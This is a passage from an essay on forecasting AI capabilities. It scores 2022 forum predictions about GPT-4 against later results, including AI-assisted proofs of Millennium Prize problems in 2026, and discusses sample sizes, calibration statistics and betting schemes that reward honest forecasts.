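The larger groups are a better choice. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, puts the typical effect in psychology at about 0.4, which requires 100 people per group, and notes that effects in a replication of 28 published findings averaged only 0.15. Ratings based on 20 comparisons each also contain some error, which makes real differences harder to detect. At 20 comparisons per feat, rating 256 answers requires 2,560 choices, or about 50 judges making 50 choices each. Rating 700 answers would require 140 judges at the same workload.

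These numbers are enough to compare two groups, but not to test whether the choice between word and number matters more for success than for failure. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, if the effect is 70% smaller in one column than in the other, each group has to be four times as large. Groups of 64 would become groups of 256, or 1,024 people in total. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives an even larger multiple when the difference between columns is half the main effect.

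Finding no difference between groups of 64 wouldn't show that the wording has a negligible effect either. Brysbaert calculates that it takes about 430 people per group to show that an effect is smaller than 0.2 in either direction.

Bayesed's thread falls far short of this. It had only one group, and even two groups of seven would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.6 standard deviations. More replies couldn't have separated the effects of the two wordings, because everyone who opened the thread could see both "could plausibly" in the title and "5%" in the text.

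## Checking the answers against what AI systems did

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, less than seven months after bayesed posted *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?* At launch, GPT-4 had not clearly achieved any feat named in that thread. In the thread about failures, the clearest mistake was about one of the easiest tasks, stating today's date.

The table scores the main answers from both threads. The first eight rows are possible successes and the last four are predicted failures.

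| Claim about GPT-4 | Stated confidence | Evidence at launch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach grandmaster on Codeforces | None, but the question asked for 5% | OpenAI's technical report gave it a rating of 392; grandmaster starts at 2400 | Not achieved |
| Match the best translation systems in every language, without fine-tuning | About 5% | Strong in widely spoken languages, behind specialized systems in many others | Not achieved |
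| Tutor most undergraduate topics as well as a middling professional | 10–20% | Khan Academy announced a tutor built on it the same day, but it still made mistakes in math | Arguable |
| The same, plus nontrivial advice on graduate research | 5% | No agreed test of "nontrivial" | Too vague |
| Do the work of Wolfram Alpha | 2% | Often got exact calculations wrong | Not achieved |
| Write novels to fit a reader's chosen scenario | None | The standard version could handle only about 6,000 words at once | Too vague |
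| Scare Yudkowsky into cutting his expected time to disaster by 75% | None | No before-and-after figures to compare | Too vague |
| Solve alignment | None | Researchers are still working on it | Not achieved |
| Fail to reverse short strings of text | 65% | Better than GPT-3, but still made mistakes | Unclear |
| Fail to state today's date | 90%, later 80% | The model had no clock, but ChatGPT gave it the date | Wrong for the product |
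| Fail to match a human beginner at a new board game | About 90% | Often tried illegal moves even in chess | Probably right |
| Fail to run at reasonable speed on a home gaming computer | Above 99% | OpenAI kept the model on its own servers | Right |

The tutoring feat came closest to being achieved. Gregory Kestin and colleagues tested a tutor built on GPT-4 in a Harvard physics course in fall 2023, and students learned more from it than from a well-taught class. But the researchers had given the tutor worked solutions, and the study covered only two physics lessons, while the answer specified "most topics". Even if the feat counts as achieved, the respondent had given it a 10–20% chance, not 5%.

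The string-reversal forecaster did describe a standard, expecting GPT-4 to do slightly better than GPT-3 but worse than an elementary school student. The comparison with GPT-3 was too pessimistic. Scoring the comparison with a student would require giving schoolchildren the same strings, and the result would depend on the children's age and the length of the strings.

### When later systems managed the feats

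The Codeforces respondent's revised forecast is easier to score than most. They were right that no model would reach grandmaster in 2023. The best attempt that year was probably Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2, which by the company's estimate did better than about 85% of contestants. The respondent also thought a model was "quite unlikely" to reach grandmaster in 2024. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had a rating of 2727, well above the grandmaster level. The public couldn't use o3 until April 2025, so the forecast about 2024 was wrong only if an announcement counts.

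Nine days after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT consult outside services, including Wolfram Alpha. Consulting Wolfram Alpha is not really what the respondent meant by solving the same problem. In July 2023, ChatGPT subscribers got a version that could write and run its own programs. This is a fairer match, and it also makes reversing a string trivial. For models without tools, the change came with "reasoning" models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024. These write out intermediate steps before answering, so they can work through a string letter by letter.

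The translation feat has no reliable date because the respondent wrote "every language", and thousands of languages have no standard test. By 2024, general language models were among the best systems in the main annual translation competition, but it covered only eleven language pairs.

The 2022 forecast about learning an unfamiliar board game from its rules has the same difficulty. The nearest result is the Pokémon forecast on Ajeya Cotra's list, which came true by August 2026, but Pokémon isn't unfamiliar to a model trained on many guides to it. A proper test needs an unpublished game and some human beginners.

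GPT-4 never became available to download, so the forecast about running it on a home computer is still right. But in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a free model that runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and does better than the original GPT-4 on many tests. If the forecast had been about "a model as good as GPT-4", it would have been wrong within two and a half years of GPT-4's launch.

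### The Millennium Prize forecast

The boldest forecast in the success thread came from the respondent who chose translation. They expected some system, not necessarily GPT-4, to be superhuman at theorem proving "around the time of GPT-4", and an AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems within five years. Another commenter replied that this "would be truly shocking" even within a decade, and that they wouldn't expect it before AGI was "the world superpower".

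The first respondent's argument relied on self-play, in which programs became very strong at chess and Go by playing against themselves. They thought AI would quickly overtake human mathematicians once somebody found the equivalent for mathematics. The other commenter didn't deny that this would happen, but claimed that AI would transform the world first.

Superhuman theorem proving did not arrive with GPT-4, but the five-year forecast came true almost a year before its deadline. The primary source is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can. It constructed a vortex that starts from rest under a smooth outside force and spirals inward, shrinking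 and speeding up while its energy stays finite.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Alpöge credits the discovery to "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model.

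The primary record of the checking is *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dated the next day. In it, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers to confirm that the proof is valid. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files without errors.

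### Whether an AI solved it

The respondent wrote only "solved by an AI", without saying how much human help was allowed, and people contributed to both proofs. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a related result made it look promising. They also passed useful ideas between groups of agents. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the Navier–Stokes work relied heavily on a strategy by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had already produced this kind of breakdown, but only with an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem.

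The Navier–Stokes proof still counts on an ordinary reading, because mathematicians also build on each other's strategies and the agents supplied the step that nobody had managed. The Riemann proof is harder to classify from the phrase "working with Claude", but the forecast is correct without it.

Other forecasters used stricter or looser rules. Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI "operating independently" would solve such a problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The Forecasting Research Institute's wording for its expert panel, given in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, also counts an AI that "substantially" assists. The table shows these next to the AI researchers' survey.

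| Who | Forecast | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent in the 2022 thread | Expected within 5 years | "Solved by an AI" |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance within 27 years | A leading lab could do it in under a year if it chose to |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solves it or substantially assists |
| Metaculus, as of June 2026 | Median of December 2035 | AI works independently and a journal publishes the proof |

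Winning a prize would be a poor test of success here. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that nobody had collected any of the prize money by December 3, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it for Navier–Stokes. People could also disagree, under the Metaculus rule, about how independent the agents were.

The researchers' survey defines "feasible" to allow a lab almost a year to do the work, so the milestone may have passed in late 2025, before anyone had a proof. Grace and colleagues put the 50% point for publishable theorems at 22 years, only five years sooner than for famous unsolved problems.

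### How wrong the pessimists were

A forecast with its 50% point 27 years away still allows for success after three. If the chance of success were the same every year, the chance over the first three years would be about 7%. The survey's actual curve may have started higher or lower, but the researchers as a group probably considered success that early unlikely rather than impossible. The panel gave a low probability directly, at 10% by 2027. A panelist who believed that could have answered a threshold question at 10% with "solve a Millennium Prize problem".

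Forecasters underestimated AI again after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

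These misses are all in the same direction, but they're less independent than they look, because anyone who didn't foresee how quickly AI would improve at mathematics in 2026 would have been wrong about both problems. It's also easy to give the optimist in the thread too much credit, because we remember this forecast for coming true. The same person also expected superhuman theorem proving around GPT-4's release, which didn't happen.

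The pessimist's mistake about order seems more informative, because AI solved two of the problems while it was still far from running the world. Williams suggests that AI might solve the toughest math problems yet struggle to plan a wedding, and Cotra's list showed roughly the same pattern. A person can be right about the general pace of AI and still name the wrong feats if they expect them in the wrong order.

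### What a count of successes can show

Suppose a researcher collects 20 feats that respondents put at 5%, and that the feats succeed or fail independently. If 5% is right, the chance that none succeeds is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

So 20 failures are ordinary. The researcher would need 59 failures in a row to reject 5% as too high at the usual significance level, because 59 calibrated answers have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

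Successes are more informative because they should be rare. If 20 feats each have a 5% chance, we expect one success. Three or more would occur 7.5% of the time, and four or more only 1.6% of the time. So four successes would be decent evidence that the stated chance was too low and the feats respondents named were too modest.

The next table shows how often 20 independent feats would give each result if their true chance were different from 5%.

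| True chance of each feat | No successes in 20 | Four or more successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | Less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 36% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 20% | 1% | 59% |

If feats that respondents gave a 5% chance really had a 10% chance, four or more would succeed only 13% of the time, so the researcher would usually miss the error. Stated chances that are too high are even harder to catch, since feats with a true chance of 1% would produce 59 straight failures only 55% of the time.

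The 2022 thread is much too small to show whether the group was well calibrated. Three of its feats have both a clear result and a probability, if we accept the question's 5% for Codeforces, and all three failed. At probabilities of 5%, 5% and 2%, that would happen 88% of the time. If each feat had really been four times as likely, all three would still have failed 59% of the time.

### Twenty feats, but only one GPT-4

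Answers about a single model aren't independent, because an unexpectedly strong GPT-4 might have reached grandmaster level, matched the best translators and replaced Wolfram Alpha all at once.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is a great leap forward. If it is, each of 20 feats has an independent 50% chance of success, and if it isn't, they all fail. Each feat then has exactly a 5% chance, so a respondent who says 5% is perfectly calibrated. But the number of successes looks nothing like the independent case:

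| Result for 20 feats at 5% | Independent feats | One model that may be a leap |
|---|---|---|
| No successes | 36% | 90% |
| One to three successes | 63% | About 0.01% |
| Four or more successes | 1.6% | 10% |

A researcher who used the four-success rule would now have a 10% chance of wrongly judging perfectly calibrated respondents to be miscalibrated. The model would most likely, by far, have no successes, and the researcher would learn almost nothing from that result.

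Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of answers. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, then n answers give about as precise an estimate of the success rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. In the example, ρ is about 0.47, so the 20 feats are worth only two independent ones. Adding more feats hardly helps, because even a million of them would be worth about 2.1. The real correlation between feats is unknown and surely varies. Programming and mathematics probably rise together more than programming and novel-writing do.

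Asking about more models would help more than asking for more feats from each model. A researcher could ask the same question before each major release from several companies and count the successes over many years. The results wouldn't be fully independent, since one discovery can improve every company's models, but they would at least reflect more than one unexpected advance. Asking also for feats at 25% and 50% probability would produce some successes sooner.

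Ordinary forecasts can be checked against far more outcomes than forecasts of AI feats can. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration across all the questions therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration about advanced AI.

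### Paying people for honest answers

A respondent who names a feat at 5% should be equally willing to take either side of a bet at 19 to 1. The person betting on success risks $1 to win $19, and neither side has an advantage at 5% because 0.05 × $19 = 0.95 × $1.

But it matters who picks the side. Suppose the questioner simply makes respondents bet on the feats they name. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit on a $1 bet is

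19p − (1 − p) = 20p − 1.

Someone who gives GPT-4 a 90% chance of translating a news article expects to make $17 by naming that feat and nothing by naming one they give a 5% chance, so they'll name the translation. If respondents have to bet against their feats instead, they'll name something close to impossible and almost certainly collect a dollar.

A better rule is to have the respondent name the feat and somebody else then choose which side of the bet to take, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. A feat that is clearly too easy or too hard gives the other person an advantage, so the respondent does best to aim for a 5% chance. This works well only if the other person knows about as much as the respondent. A respondent who knows that the other person underestimates GPT-4 can name an easier feat and expect to get the better side of the bet.

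Even this bet tests only the stated probability. A respondent could write, "GPT-4 will guess which number from 1 to 20 I have sealed in an envelope." If they pick the number at random, the chance is exactly 5%, so nobody can gain an advantage by betting against them, but the feat is worthless as a forecast of capabilities. The bet gives them no reason to spend an hour looking for a more impressive feat.

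Scoring rules for ordinary forecasts are also flawed if respondents may choose the feat, because the rules reward not only honest probabilities but also the choice of feats with little uncertainty. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a feat at 10%, about 0.05 at 5% and about 0.01 at 1%. If respondents could choose any probability from 1% to 10%, as in bayesed's option, one who wanted a good score would always choose 1%.

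### Paying people to keep looking

To reward the search as well, the payment has to depend on impressiveness. In one method, independent judges rank a list of feats. The respondent then draws a line on the list and buys a $1 ticket for every feat up to that line. Each ticket pays $20 if GPT-4 can do the feat.

The expected profit from each ticket is again 20p − 1. Here are the profits for someone with these beliefs about four feats:

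| Feat, from least to most impressive | Chance of success | Expected profit on the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a news article | 90% | $17.00 |
| Tutor undergraduates | 15% | $2.00 |
| Reach grandmaster on Codeforces | 5% | $0.00 |
| Prove a famous conjecture | 0.5% | −$0.90 |

Stopping at translation would give up the $2 from tutoring, and going on to the conjecture would lose 90 cents. The respondent does best by drawing the line where the chance reaches 5%. Unlike the single bet, this method penalizes an answer that is too modest, even if it's a good forecast of something else. It's a version of the method statisticians use to score quantile forecasts.

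The method has drawbacks. Someone has to test every feat on the list, and if a few unlikely feats come before a likelier one, the respondent may stop early to avoid being penalized for them. The method also replaces the open question with a list. Researchers could build the list from an earlier group's open answers, but the people drawing lines would get no reward for thinking of something new.

For an open question, the questioner could offer a prize for the most impressive feat that a second group gives at least a 5% chance. This rewards searching and doesn't require waiting for the model. But it also rewards guessing what the second group will think, so a respondent with unusual knowledge of AI might do better to hide it. In 2022, someone who expected a Millennium Prize solution within five years would have been unlikely to win if the second group found the idea "truly shocking". A single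 large prize also favors the feat the second group most overestimates, which repeats the selection error.

It may be better to pay everyone a flat fee and check directly whether they named the most impressive feat they could. The questioner can do this without waiting for an AI release. After respondents have answered, the questioner shows them the other feats and asks whether any is both more impressive than their own and at least 5% likely. If someone who named "tutor undergraduates" says yes to "reach grandmaster on Codeforces", they could have given a more impressive first answer.
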